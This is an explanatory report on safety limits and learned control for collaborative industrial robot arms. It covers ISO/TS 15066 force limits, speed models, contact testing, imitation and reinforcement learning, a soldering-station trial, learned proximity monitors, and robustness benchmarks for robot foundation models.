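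ISO/TS 15066 adopted these values in 2016. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes them unchanged in Annex M. Consistent with this, *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (Kirschner, Huber and colleagues, 2026) takes effective masses for the hand and arm from ISO 10218-2 that match those in tables of the 2016 values. ISO (2025) classes the annex as informative, so it is guidance and not a requirement in itself.

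Researchers have criticised the limits. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens et al., 2022) argues that a value measured at one point may not hold for a whole body region, because sensitivity varies a lot even within small areas. The Mainz researchers also applied pressure slowly, unlike the impact of a moving robot arm. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han et al., 2019) reports pain measurements from collisions with 90 Korean men, and *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (Han, Park et al., 2024) reports the force at which impacts become painful. DGUV has submitted its own impact tests for the next revision of the standard.

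Measurements from July 2026 suggest that a larger contact surface does not always hurt less at the same force. Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, pressed three square plungers against six points on the arms and hands of 11 men. Just above the elbow, pain began on average at 20 newtons with the 7-millimetre plunger, 64 with the 14-millimetre one and 32 with the 24-millimetre one. At all six points, the medium plunger took the most force to cause pain. Because such studies usually use this size, existing thresholds may be too high for other surfaces.

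The study was small, its results varied widely, and the experimenter raised the force with a hand crank. Lucas and colleagues also cite evidence that younger women feel pain at lower pressures than men of the same age, but they tested only men. Earlier work they cite found that it takes about three times as much force to injure someone as to cause slight pain, so the new figures cast more doubt on whether the limits prevent pain than on whether they prevent injury.

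### From force to speed

An integrator can set an arm's speed far more easily than the force of a collision. ISO/TS 15066 links the two with a simple model, which Zanella and colleagues derive step by step. In the model, the robot is a block of mass m_robot moving at speed v, the body part is a block of mass m_person at rest, and the soft tissue between them is a spring of stiffness k.

On contact the spring compresses until both blocks move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that speed is v·m_robot/(m_robot + m_person). The two blocks now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before, and the spring holds the difference:

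½·μ·v², where μ = 1/(1/m_person + 1/m_robot)

The quantity μ is the effective mass of the collision, and it is always smaller than the lighter of the two blocks. A spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/(2k). Setting the two energies equal, with F as the force limit, gives the permitted speed of the robot relative to the person:

v = F/√(μk)

The specification sets m_robot to half the mass of the arm's moving parts plus the whole payload. Zanella and colleagues calculate about 5.5 kilograms for a Franka Panda, a light research and assembly arm, with no tool attached. The other constants below come from the table in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023). The table's force limits match DGUV's.

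For a free hand, μ is 0.54 kilograms, and v = 280/√(0.54 × 75,000), or 1.4 m/s. For the chest, μ is 4.8 kilograms, and v = 280/√(4.8 × 25,000), or 0.8 m/s.

| | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the body part in the model | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
| Stiffness | 75 N/mm | 25 N/mm |
| Force limit, free impact | 280 N | 280 N |
| Permitted speed, free impact | 1.4 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| Force limit, clamped | 140 N | 140 N |
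| Permitted speed, clamped | 0.22 m/s | 0.38 m/s |

The arm has to approach the chest more slowly than a free hand, even though the chest is a third as stiff and has the same force limit. A free hand is light and moves aside, while the chest has much of the body's weight behind it. A trapped body part cannot move, so the model treats its mass as infinite and μ becomes the robot's full 5.5 kilograms. The speed limit is then lower for the hand than for the chest, at only 0.22 m/s.

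ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for clamping but, as Zanella and colleagues point out, keeps the hand's mass at 0.6 kilograms. That would permit a speed of 0.7 m/s, three times what the clamped model gives. If the arm reliably retreats and the integrator allows the short peak of 280 newtons, the clamped model gives 0.44 m/s, still well below 0.7.

Even an arm that stops on contact needs a speed limit. In the model, the force on a free hand peaks about four milliseconds after the first touch, and the force on the chest after about 22. Stopping shortens any clamping that follows, but it comes too late to reduce the initial peak much. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes the arm respond to contact as if it were lighter, which would raise the permitted speed. They report higher speeds in simulation, but a real arm's sensors and motors would have to react within those few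 milliseconds.

In 2022, Kirschner and colleagues tested the model's force predictions on four commercial arms, using a fixed gauge. For a trapped hand, they chose speeds at which the model predicted a peak force of 280 newtons. A Techman TM5 moving at 0.28 m/s produced 427 newtons at one point and 292 at another about 20 centimetres farther out. For the Franka arm, they also tried a more exact mass, calculated from the arm's posture. This allowed a higher speed of 0.55 m/s, and the force reached 413 newtons. For a person's back, the model mostly overestimated the force and would have slowed the arms unnecessarily. The model is useful for planning a cell, but its errors are too large for it to replace measurement.

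### Testing a finished cell

In the lathe cell, the risk assessment might show that the gripper can trap the operator's hand against the door frame. The integrator fixes a gauge at that spot. The gauge contains a force sensor, a spring as stiff as a hand and a layer of rubber-like material in place of soft tissue. A pressure sensor on the surface shows whether an edge concentrates the load. The arm then runs its program and presses into the gauge, which DGUV says should record at least 1,000 readings a second.

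The integrator compares the peak force, the lasting force and the highest pressure with the limits. If the force is too high, the arm has to move more slowly or push less hard. If the pressure is still too high, the integrator has to change the shape of the tool or add padding. Zanella and colleagues suggest that increasing the contact area from one to two square centimetres allows twice the speed. Under DGUV's rules, the arm often can't move that fast, because the force limit still applies. On the back of the hand, the pressure limit over one square centimetre already amounts to 190 newtons, more than the 140 allowed.

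DGUV also tells integrators to ignore any speed or force limit that is not a safety function. If the program moves the arm at 0.2 m/s but no safety function stops it from reaching 1 m/s, the integrator must assume 1 m/s in the test. ISO's *Robotics* (2023) specifies how to measure contact, including the instruments and their calibration. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has an annex on validating such cells.

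The result holds only for the cell as tested. A new gripper may have a narrower edge, a heavier casting adds its full mass to m_robot, and a new path can bring the arm to a different spot in a different posture. DGUV therefore calls for new measurements after a change of program or parts. It also calls for yearly inspections because joints and brakes wear.

Kirschner and colleagues needed about 52 minutes to find a safe speed for one contact point and one body part. Doing this for three points and two body parts after a minor change to the cell takes more than five hours. They concluded that the time required makes flexible cells uneconomical.

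### A soldering iron, a sharp edge and a heavy load

A hot soldering iron burns skin however lightly it touches, so a robot arm carrying one can pass every test with a force gauge and still cause a serious injury. ISO 10218-2 refers integrators to a separate standard on hot surfaces. The practical solution is to keep people away from the tip with a guard or by monitoring their distance.

The force and pressure limits assume blunt contact, so they do not cover sharp workpieces. In 2026, Kirschner and colleagues tested sharp contact on pig feet in place of human hands. A pendulum representing the robot, with a mass of about 1.4 to 9.5 kilograms, struck the feet at 1 to 2 m/s with a wedge, an edge or a 1.6-millimetre metal sheet. In 1,080 impacts, they recorded 107 skin cuts and seven tendon injuries. The formula permits 1.4 m/s for a free hand, which is within the tested range, so an integrator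 who applied it to a sharp casting could approve a speed that cuts skin. Glancing blows did less damage than perpendicular ones. Pig skin differs in thickness from human skin, so the researchers' energy limits are only a first estimate.

The formula also handles heavy payloads poorly. Suppose an arm with 200 kilograms of moving parts carries a 30-kilogram casting, making m_robot 130 kilograms. The permitted speed for a free hand is 1.3 m/s, hardly less than for the light arm, because μ depends mostly on the hand's small mass. But the heavy arm keeps nearly all its energy after the hand moves aside, and it may go on to hit the operator's chest or crush the hand against the lathe. The limit for a clamped hand is 0.045 m/s. DGUV considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for this kind of protection.

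### When every path is new

For a contact test, the integrator needs to know the arm's path, which isn't possible in advance if a learned controller plans a new one for each casting. A controller that handles one casting every ten seconds around the clock produces 8,640 paths a day. Measuring one contact point takes 52 minutes, so measuring one on each of those paths would take nearly 7,500 hours. The integrator also cannot safely test a few paths and assume the rest are similar, because the Techman arm's force changed by 135 newtons over about 20 centimetres.

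The simplest approach is to cap the arm's speed everywhere at a value that is safe for the worst contact. If the person's position is unknown, the worst contact is a face trapped against something, and Zanella and colleagues calculate a cap of 0.10 m/s for the Franka arm. At that speed, an arm that travels six metres per casting would take a minute, compared with three seconds at 2 m/s. If safety functions keep the arm away from the head, a trapped hand sets the limit and the journey takes 27 seconds. If the layout also rules out clamping and contact with the lower legs, the chest sets the limit and the journey takes about 7.5 seconds. The cap assumes a blunt surface, so the integrator also has to stop the controller from turning a sharp rim outwards.

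Kirschner and colleagues propose measuring an arm's collision force in advance at different speeds and positions. An integrator can use the resulting collision map to look up a promising speed, and so needs fewer trials. With a dense enough map, the integrator could set a separate speed cap for each part of the workspace. However, each type of arm needs a large set of measurements, and a different tool or payload may make them unreliable.

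Another option is a robot too weak to do much harm on any path. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 defines a Class I robot as one whose moving parts weigh at most ten kilograms, and which cannot exceed 250 millimetres per second or 50 newtons. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) notes that 50 newtons is below the pain limits for every body region studied. However, it interprets the figure as a clamping force, and an impact can be harder. By the two-mass model, a ten-kilogram robot that hits a face at full speed produces about 105 newtons, against a limit of 65. Such a robot is also slow, and a sharp tool would still be dangerous.

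Another option is to slow the arm only when someone is near. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) criticises most force-limiting methods for assuming that contact is always possible, which slows the robot even when the person is far away. It describes earlier proposals that switch between monitoring distance and limiting force. Switching lets the robot move faster while the area is empty, but it requires reliable sensors, and the robot must still limit its force whenever the operator comes close.

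A more ambitious approach is to limit the arm's energy, whatever path it takes. One method, called an energy tank, uses the controller's software to track an energy budget. The budget starts at a fixed amount, and the controller can add energy to the arm's motion only while some is left. Zanella and colleagues cite work in which a learned controller did its task within such a budget. In principle, nobody then has to check each path in advance.

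The energy budget is hard to choose because too small a budget can stop the arm before it finishes its task, and too large a budget offers little protection. The two-mass model allows the Franka arm 5.3 joules before it hits a free hand but only 0.13 joules before it clamps one, a fortyfold difference. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, used an energy tank because they considered the standard's speed formula too conservative. Zanella and colleagues point out that their energy limit is even stricter, because it treats every body part as clamped.

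Energy alone does not determine the injury either. A needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy and cause very different injuries, and even a modest amount can be dangerous if an arm releases it suddenly. ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a draft standard for contact with any moving machine, accounts for the area of contact by limiting energy per square centimetre, but a controller would then have to predict which surface will hit the person. An integrator can rely on an energy limit in a contact test only if the limit is a safety function. Software that keeps a learned controller within its energy budget only most of the time does not qualify.

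## How does machine learning let a robot cope with changing parts and surroundings?

When castings arrive jumbled, the robot has to work out a new motion from camera images for each one. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) sort robot control into five levels. The first level is fixed programs, and the second is programs that sensors can adjust. The third is learned controllers for a single task, and the fourth is broadly trained models that a plant can adapt with little effort. The fifth is generalists that would take on a new job from an instruction or a demonstration, as a human worker does. Kube and colleagues think current models have reached the fourth level but not the fifth. Each step up should reduce the engineering needed per job, which matters most to plants that make many products in small numbers.

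*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a factory station that combines fixed programs with learned controllers for single tasks. The station inserts three power cables into an electric motor's circuit board and solders them. Machines already did the production line's winding, dipping and welding, but a skilled worker still soldered by hand. The motors lie at random angles on a table, the cables bend, and the clearance between a cable tip and its hole is 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres. All the researchers work for Neuromeka, the South Korean robot maker that runs the factory.

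### Look, move, look again

In visual servoing, a camera takes an image, software estimates how far the gripper is from its goal, the arm moves, and the cycle repeats. The estimates can be rough because each cycle corrects the error left by the last. If each estimate is wrong by a tenth of the remaining distance, a gripper that starts ten centimetres away is one centimetre off after the first move and one millimetre off after the second.

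The classical version needs no learning. Software finds the cable tip and the hole in the image and measures the error e between them in pixels. A matrix L states how far these features shift in the image when the arm moves a little. The controller then commands the motion

u = −λ(LᵀL + μI)⁻¹Lᵀe

The constant λ sets how much of the error to correct at each step, and μ prevents huge commands when the image gives little information. In one dimension, with μ at zero, the formula becomes u = −λe/L. If one millimetre of motion shifts the cable tip by five pixels and the tip is 20 pixels off, a λ of 0.5 moves the arm two millimetres and leaves an error of ten pixels for the next step. When Kim and colleagues tried this method, reflections from the circuit board and hidden features often led the software to the wrong point.

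The robot uses a trained neural network to position its gripper when picking up motors. Software first blacks out everything in the wrist camera's image except one motor. The network then predicts a shift in three directions and a rotation that should bring the gripper to the right pose above that motor. The robot's ordinary controller converts the pose into joint angles and moves the arm. These steps repeat until the predicted correction falls below half a centimetre and half a degree. A fixed program then lowers the gripper and closes it.

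The training data were cheap to collect. An operator placed the gripper in the correct pose and then steered it randomly around the motor while the camera recorded. If s₀ is the starting pose and s_t the pose at time t, the correct answer for the image at time t is

a = s_t⁻¹s₀

which is simply the motion back to the start. Nobody had to demonstrate a good approach. Eight recordings, lasting eight minutes in total, were enough.

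### Copying an operator

Visual servoing suits tasks in which only the final position matters. When a robot pushes a flexible cable into a tight hole, the arm's motion along the way matters too, and engineers find it hard to write rules for that motion. In imitation learning, a person instead demonstrates the task, and a network learns to reproduce the motions.

A Neuromeka operator steered the arm through 180 cable insertions with a 3D mouse, which took about 19 minutes. Twenty times a second, the system recorded images from two cameras on the worktable, the arm's position and the operator's command. Training then adjusted the network to minimize the average difference between its output and the operator's commands.

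In use, a small separate network first locates the three holes in the circuit board. The control program selects one, and software cuts a 60-by-60-pixel square around it from each camera's image. The main network receives these two squares, the hole's coordinates and the arm's position, and outputs a short sequence of motions called an action chunk. The arm carries out five of these motions in a quarter of a second, and then the network processes new images. The squares look much alike for all three holes, so the same network can handle them all. Cables that the robot has already soldered mostly fall outside the squares.

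The images show too little detail to distinguish a stuck cable from an inserted one, so a force sensor under the motor helps tell them apart. If the load rises too far, a fixed rule makes the robot pull the cable back by 2.5 to 4 millimetres, and the controller tries again. The network also outputs a probability that the cable is fully inserted. In training, the last 0.4 seconds of each demonstration counted as success. When the probability exceeds 0.95, the program stops the controller and moves on.

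One drawback of demonstrations by a skilled operator is that they contain few mistakes. Suppose the network leaves the cable one millimetre to the side of where any operator had it. The next image then differs from those in the training data, so the next motion is likely to be worse, and the error grows. This difference between the conditions in training and those in use is called a distribution shift, and here the controller itself causes it.

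### Demonstrating the way out of a mistake

A common remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Engineers run the trained controller until it fails. A person then demonstrates the correct action from that point, and the engineers add the demonstration to the data and retrain the controller. Kim and colleagues added five such corrections for cable insertion and 14 for soldering, totalling less than a minute of recordings. Some covered motor positions missing from the original data, and others taught the network to recognise a finished task.

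Corrections made a larger difference in *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), which the robotics team of the Chinese company Meituan published in November. The team tested two large models on folding a garment within two minutes. With successful demonstrations alone, neither model succeeded in any of 30 trials. Both improved substantially after people took control during failures and showed how to recover.

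Ordinary DAgger keeps the correction and discards the mistake. Meituan's variant uses both. When the robot is about to fail, the operator returns it to an earlier position and demonstrates a better continuation from there. The model learns to predict the bad continuation, a₋, as well as the good one, a₊, and the robot then executes

a = a₋ + γ(a₊ − a₋)

With γ = 1, the result is just the good prediction. Meituan sets γ to 1.25, which pushes the motion a little further from the mistake.

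### Trial and error

In reinforcement learning, the robot tries the task, a score rates the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The robot can in principle find a better method than its human teachers used. One recent form, RECAP, also learns from demonstrations and corrections. It costs the robot one point per time step and a large penalty for failure. A second network, the value model, looks at the camera images and predicts the points still to come, V. The advantage of a stretch of motion is then

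A = points received + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose the value model predicts −300 points, and 50 steps later it predicts −200. The robot has lost 50 points over those steps, so the advantage is A = −50 − 200 + 300 = 50. It made faster progress than expected, so training should favour the actions it took. Kadam and Parsa (2026) report in *Vision-Language-Action Models* that RECAP more than doubled output and roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest of three tasks (folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes).

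Meituan compared RECAP with its own variant of DAgger on plugging in an Ethernet cable, using the same recordings for both. RECAP succeeded in 18 of 30 trials and the DAgger variant in 21. A difference of three trials is too small to rank the methods, but the DAgger variant is simpler because it needs no value model.

Trial and error is harder to justify on fragile parts. Neuromeka tried reinforcement learning for insertion and soldering but dropped it. The robot repeatedly damaged cable ends and the soldering iron's tip, people often had to intervene, and training frequently settled on a poor method.

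### Models that take instructions in words

All the Neuromeka controllers serve one product. A robotic foundation model, by contrast, is a large learned controller that developers train on many tasks or robots so users can adapt it to new ones with little data. The most prominent kind, the vision-language-action model, takes images and an instruction in words and outputs robot motions. Kadam and Parsa trace the name to Google's RT-2 of 2023, which started from a model trained on images and text from the web and expressed robot motions as text.

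Developers hope that knowledge from the web carries over to physical work, for example by helping a robot recognise a tool it has never handled. The evidence is mixed. In tests of π0.5, a 2025 model from the American company Physical Intelligence, web data mainly helped with objects that were missing from the robot data. Kadam and Parsa note that the effect of web data on overall success was not statistically significant, whereas data from other robots and other places clearly helped in unfamiliar homes.

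Meituan's model shows how such systems work at the end of 2026. Its developers first trained it on 147 million examples of images with text and 15,060 hours of robot recordings, more than a quarter of them simulated. The recordings came from 12 types of robot, so the team converted them all to a common format. This format describes each arm with ten numbers: three for the hand's position, six for its orientation and one for how far the gripper is closed. The team then trained the model to output smooth motions in this format. Finally, they adapted it to each test task with several hundred demonstrations and corrections.

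While the robot works, the model receives images from three cameras, one above and one on each wrist, along with the instruction and the current pose of both arms. It starts with random numbers in place of the next 50 motions and refines them step by step into a usable sequence. It learned to do this by reconstructing demonstrated motions to which the developers had added noise. This method, called flow matching, works well for tasks that have several good solutions. If half the demonstrations went left around a box and half went right, a network that learned the average would drive the arm into the box, but a model that starts from random numbers can produce either route.

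Other software converts the hand poses into joint angles and sends them to the motors 30 times a second. At that rate, 50 motions last 1.7 seconds, but the model produces a new sequence about every third of a second. To avoid a jerk at each change, the software discards up to four motions that are already out of date and blends the rest with what remains of the old sequence:

q_i = (1 − α_i)·q_i(old) + α_i·q_i(new), where α_i = i/(L − 1)

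L is the number of motions in the overlap, and α rises from 0 at the first motion to 1 at the last. With Meituan's settings, L is about 36, so the new sequence has a weight of only about a quarter by the time the next one arrives. The arm moves smoothly but takes a while to respond to a change in the scene, so a faster system has to stop it if a person steps in front of it.

Other models leave longer gaps between predictions. According to *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026), π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, runs every half second and takes at most a tenth of a second each time. A factory could use the idle time to control several robots from one processor, but each robot would move for half a second at a time without new images.

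Several other developers released new versions in 2026. In April, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) presented *π0.7*, a model that takes pictures of intermediate goals as well as instructions. According to Kadam and Parsa, each recording in its training data is labelled for quality, so the model can learn from poor attempts without copying them. It also folded laundry with a type of robot for which it had seen no laundry demonstrations. NVIDIA trained GR00T N1.7, from a series for humanoid robots, partly on 20,000 hours of video that people filmed from their own viewpoint. On 10 November, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026) calls the company's most capable model of this kind.

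### One model for the whole job, or a program that calls skills

Neuromeka used a conventional program to run the soldering station, rather than training one model to do everything from picking up the motor to finishing the last joint. The program goes through a fixed list of steps, calling a learned controller where parts vary and replaying taught waypoints everywhere else. Each learned controller signals when it has finished. If a cable is not in place within a time limit, the program makes the robot discard it and fetch another.

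The strongest argument for a single general model is that it spares each plant this engineering. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) points out that companies in fields as different as construction and surgery cannot all solve robot control from scratch. The company found that adapting its models took much the same steps for every customer: collecting demonstrations, training, testing, and using the failures to choose the next demonstrations. Since October it has offered this process as an online service. After four days of work with the service, the robot maker Almond had its robot removing rough edges from spacers used in the robot's own assembly, although the evidence is a video, not a measured success rate. Most customers ran the model on remote servers, and some had trouble with their network connections.

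Neuromeka's training recordings totaled only 41 minutes, but development and installation took about a year. Engineers went through five designs for cable insertion alone and had to think of features specific to the task, such as the square around each hole. Kim and colleagues concede that jobs without clear steps or visual features might need far more data.

Engineers can test each step of a modular system separately, find which one failed, and add a safeguard without retraining the rest. The fixed motions are fast and repeatable. Narrow tasks also need little data. Kim and colleagues showed this advantage by comparing Neuromeka's controllers with a version of π0.5 adapted using the same amount of data. Over 150 trials per step, Neuromeka's controllers succeeded more than 99% of the time. The π0.5 version reached the motors but often gripped them at the wrong angle. At cable insertion, it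 did worse than a conventional method with hand-written rules.

This comparison is weaker evidence about the two designs than it seems. Twenty minutes of demonstrations is very little for a large model, and π0.5 was already a year old. More importantly, Kim and colleagues tested it on one step at a time. They did not train any model for the whole job, because each demonstration would have required an operator to steer the arms with high precision for more than five minutes without a break. The results show that a specialised controller can beat a general one on a small amount of data, but not how one model for the whole job would have performed.

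Meituan also uses more than one model for long jobs. Its motion model uses only the current images, so it cannot account for anything that has left the cameras' view. A separate system of language models divides the job into steps and keeps a record of events. In one demonstration, the robot put a key in the bottom drawer of a cabinet, and a person moved it to the middle drawer while the robot was busy with a screwdriver. When a user later asked for the key, the system found the event in its record and planned to fetch the key from the middle drawer. This is more flexible than Neuromeka's fixed list of steps, but an integrator cannot review every plan the language models might produce in advance, as they could with a fixed list.

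### 108 motors without a fence

Neuromeka ran the station on its live production line until it had made 108 motors. This took 5 hours and 10 minutes, not counting three stoppages. A jam in the solder feeder caused one, and the other two happened because the operator forgot to load cables. The station had no fence, and a worker came to the table every 12 to 15 minutes to bring parts and take away finished motors.

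The robot needed 159 seconds per motor on average, compared with 141 for experienced workers. That figure leaves out the time the robot lost when it slowed or stopped for people. Dividing the whole run by 108 gives 172 seconds. Workers also pause, because Korean rules give them ten minutes' rest after every 50 minutes of work. With both kinds of interruption included, the two are almost level:

| | Without interruptions | With rest breaks or safety pauses |
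|---|---|---|
| Experienced worker | 141 s | 169 s |
| Robot | 159 s | 172 s |

The main benefit is that the worker can do something else in the meantime. Before, one person dipped the circuit boards, soldered the cables and tested the motors in turn, which took 319 seconds per motor. Kim and colleagues estimate that doing these jobs in parallel would nearly double this stage's output but raise the output of the whole production process by only about 5%.

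In a single run, the robot attempted to insert and solder 324 cables, three per motor, and succeeded with 322, or 99.4%. These successes include operations in which the robot had to retry or replace a cable. Because customers buy whole motors, the share of motors without a bad joint also matters. The two failures affected different motors, so that share was 106 of 108, or 98.1%.

In both failures, the cable tip landed on the edge of the hole, and the arm kept pushing down until the cable bent and snapped in. The cable and gripper vibrated, and for a moment the cable was fully inserted. The network's success probability rose above the threshold, so the program immediately stopped the insertion. When the vibration died down, the cable was only partly in, and it came loose during later handling. The worker found both faults in a routine check and repaired each in about 47 seconds.

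The mistake occurred when the learned controller handed over to the program. A single model for the whole job would have had no handover, but the modular design made the fault easy to trace and correct. The program now waits until the success signal has lasted for half a second. Neuromeka added this check and detectors for seven other problems only after the 108-motor run. In later tests with deliberately created faults, the new check caught every premature stop. The detector for bad solder joints found only 78% of cases, so people still have to inspect the motors.

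### A learned monitor instead of a fence

Neuromeka also used machine learning to slow the arms when someone came near. A laser scanner in the corner of the station measures the surroundings in three dimensions. Software divides the space into five-centimetre cubes and marks those that contain the robot or its tools. A neural network estimates ten times a second which cubes contain anything else, including cubes the scanner cannot see directly.

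The *stop zone* covers the space where the arms work, and the *slow zone* extends 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table. If the network marks more than 0.1% of the slow zone as occupied, the arms slow to 70% of their normal speed. If it marks more than 0.1% of the stop zone as occupied, they stop until the zone is clear, then resume automatically. In a stop zone of one cubic metre, the threshold would be eight of 8,000 cubes, so a fingertip at the edge would probably not trigger a stop. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second crosses the narrowest part of the slow zone in 0.19 seconds, enough time for the network to make about two estimates.

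Kim and colleagues chose a learned monitor because simpler distance rules had produced many false alarms in the cluttered station. They replayed recordings from the production of ten motors and found that their monitor would lengthen production by 9%, compared with 23% for a rule that stopped the arms whenever anything came within 0.2 metres of the table. But the network was trained without data from real people, using simulated boxes of random size in place of workers and less than eight minutes of real measurements from the station with nobody there. Kim and colleagues call the monitor a research prototype and have not had it certified. Whether any learned monitor could serve as a safety function is still in dispute.

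If the monitor misses someone, the arms' built-in collision stop halts them only after one has hit the person. For this stop, Kim and colleagues cite a detection method that also relies on deep learning, so the stop may share some of the monitor's weaknesses.

They also calculated how hard the arms could hit someone at the reduced speed. The faster arm carries up to 0.295 joules, below the published limit they used for a hand (0.49 joules) but 2.7 times the limit for a face (0.11 joules). They consider a blow to the head unlikely because the arms work between 0.9 and 1.2 metres above the floor, but a worker who bends over the table to load a cable could bring her face to that height. Slowing the arms to 43% of normal speed instead of 70% would meet the limit for the face but reduce output. No such limit covers the hot soldering iron that the other arm holds.

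## How often does learned control fail, and what makes it fail?

Neuromeka's station failed on two of the 324 cables it inserted and soldered, or 0.6%. Chance strongly affects a count this small, so at the same true failure rate, the station could easily fail on none of the next 324 cables, or on four.

A 95% confidence interval gives an idea of the uncertainty. Here it runs from roughly 0.1% to 2.2%. The upper end is the failure rate p at which a run this good would happen only one time in 40:

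(1 − p)³²⁴ + 324·p·(1 − p)³²³ + 52,326·p²·(1 − p)³²² = 0.025

The three terms are the chances of zero, one and two failures. The lower end is the failure rate at which two or more failures would be just as unlikely.

At the pace of the test run, the robot would handle about 500 cables in an eight-hour shift. The measured rate works out to three failures per shift, but the interval runs from one every two shifts to eleven per shift. The time lost depends on the kind of failure. Both of Neuromeka's failures spoiled a joint without stopping the robot, and a worker repaired each in 47 seconds, so eleven repairs would take under nine minutes. If each failure instead jammed the station for five minutes, eleven would stop it for 55 minutes.

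A more precise estimate of the failure rate requires more trials. If a controller completes n trials without failing, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 cables without a failure, or about 48 hours at Neuromeka's pace. That much testing is feasible for failures that spoil parts, but failures that can injure someone have to be far rarer.

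The interval also accounts only for chance variation, and it applies only if future cables, motors and lighting resemble those in the test, which lasted about five hours on one line. A batch of stiffer cables could push the failure rate above 2.2%. The test also used an older version of the station, and Neuromeka has since changed the check that caused both failures.

Results from one production line are an even weaker guide to performance on another. Kim and colleagues trained soldering controllers on ten demonstrations with a single hole, then tested them on a different hole in a new specimen that already had one cable in place. The versions that used whole camera images, including one based on π0.5, did not transfer to the new hole. Changing the language instruction given to π0.5 made no difference. Neuromeka's own controller brought the soldering tip closer to the hole because it works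 from a small square of the image around the target. Since even a different hole on a similar part can cause failure, a plant with a different product has to measure its own failure rate.

### A survey of 324 models

In March 2026, Kube and colleagues at Siemens and the University of Wuppertal judged how ready 324 robotic foundation models were for industry. They used 149 criteria in eleven groups, based on factory needs identified in the literature. Some criteria concern the model itself, and others the documentation, logging and software around it.

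Judging every model on every criterion required 48,276 decisions, too many for experts, so the team used a language model, GPT-5.1. For each decision, GPT-5.1 received one paper and one criterion in a fresh session, which kept the judgements independent. It had to answer yes or no, quote its evidence, and answer no unless the paper clearly supported a yes. The run took more than five days.

An expert separately judged three of the models, which gave 447 decisions to compare. GPT-5.1 agreed with the expert on 96.6% of them, but a program that always answered no would have agreed on 93%, because most criteria were unmet. GPT-5.1 missed 7 of the 31 criteria that the expert considered met (22.6%), and the expert disagreed with about a quarter of its 32 yes answers. Kube and colleagues call their scores a cautious lower bound. In this small sample, however, the two kinds of error nearly cancelled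 out, so the scores may be closer to a fair estimate.

The best model, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 18 of the 149 criteria, or 12%. The next four met about 11%. Scores for safety and real-time performance were among the lowest:

| Group of criteria | Models that met at least one | Average share met |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | 75.6% | 8.9% |
| Benchmarking | 75.3% | 9.9% |
| Data requirements | 70.7% | 9.7% |
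| Cost and integration | 7.1% | 0.8% |
| Working with people | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| Real-time performance | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Safety and compliance | 3.4% | 0.3% |

Only 11 of the 324 models met any safety criterion, and 16 met any real-time criterion. Even among the 50 highest-scoring models, the shares were 22% and 32%. GPT-5.1 found material about reacting safely in real time in 81% of the papers, but judged that only one model met that criterion. The overall pattern has hardly changed from year to year.

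The survey shows that developers have published little evidence on the points a factory would have to settle before letting people near the robot. Its scores are not failure rates, because a model could fail half its tasks and still score well on documentation. Research papers also seldom cover certification or the connection to a factory's other machines, and an integrator can add some of what is missing, such as an independent safety controller.

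### Changed surroundings

Tests of distribution shift measure failure more directly. Many build on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for one robot arm. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) added disturbances to these tasks and found that models were most vulnerable to changes in the camera's viewpoint and the robot's initial state.

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, ran six publicly available models, including π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, on the original tasks, the disturbed tasks and a set with reworded instructions. Despite the benchmark's name, none of the tasks is industrial. Averages across the six models were:

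| What changed | Average success | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.4% | 96.5% | 98.1% |
| Lighting | 95.4% | 93.7% | 98.5% |
| Background | 87.8% | 66.6% | 95.8% |
| Image noise | 82.5% | 67.2% | 90.2% |
| Object layout | 80.0% | 74.9% | 86.5% |
| Wording of the instruction | 70.9% | 51.2% | 82.2% |
| Robot's initial state | 60.4% | 38.4% | 75.1% |
| Camera viewpoint | 58.3% | 40.2% | 72.7% |

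Lighting changes how objects look but not where they appear in the image. Moving the camera shifts every object in the image, so the motion the model learned for the original view is wrong. A buyer could not have predicted the weak models from their scores on undisturbed tasks. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest success rate on those tasks but the lowest after camera changes.

In a different simulator, *M-WAM* (2026) reports that raising the cameras by just five centimetres lowered existing models' performance by 39 to 57 percentage points, while dimming the images to 30% of their brightness lowered it by 7 to 12. The paper's own design lost less than 7 points in either test. However, it uses depth measurements, and the researchers recalibrated it for the new camera position, which a factory could do only after someone noticed that the camera had moved.

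Hardware also drifts in ways that no camera shows. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks the same and changed only the robot's setup. They twisted camera mounts, changed lenses, misaligned the camera-to-arm calibration and wore down the gripper pads. They tested eleven kinds of change at five levels of severity, with 881,500 attempts. Across eight models, success fell from 93% with the normal setup to 91% at the mildest level, 77% at the middle level and 51% at the harshest. For the fixed camera's angle, the mildest level was a twist of two degrees and the harshest was 25 degrees.

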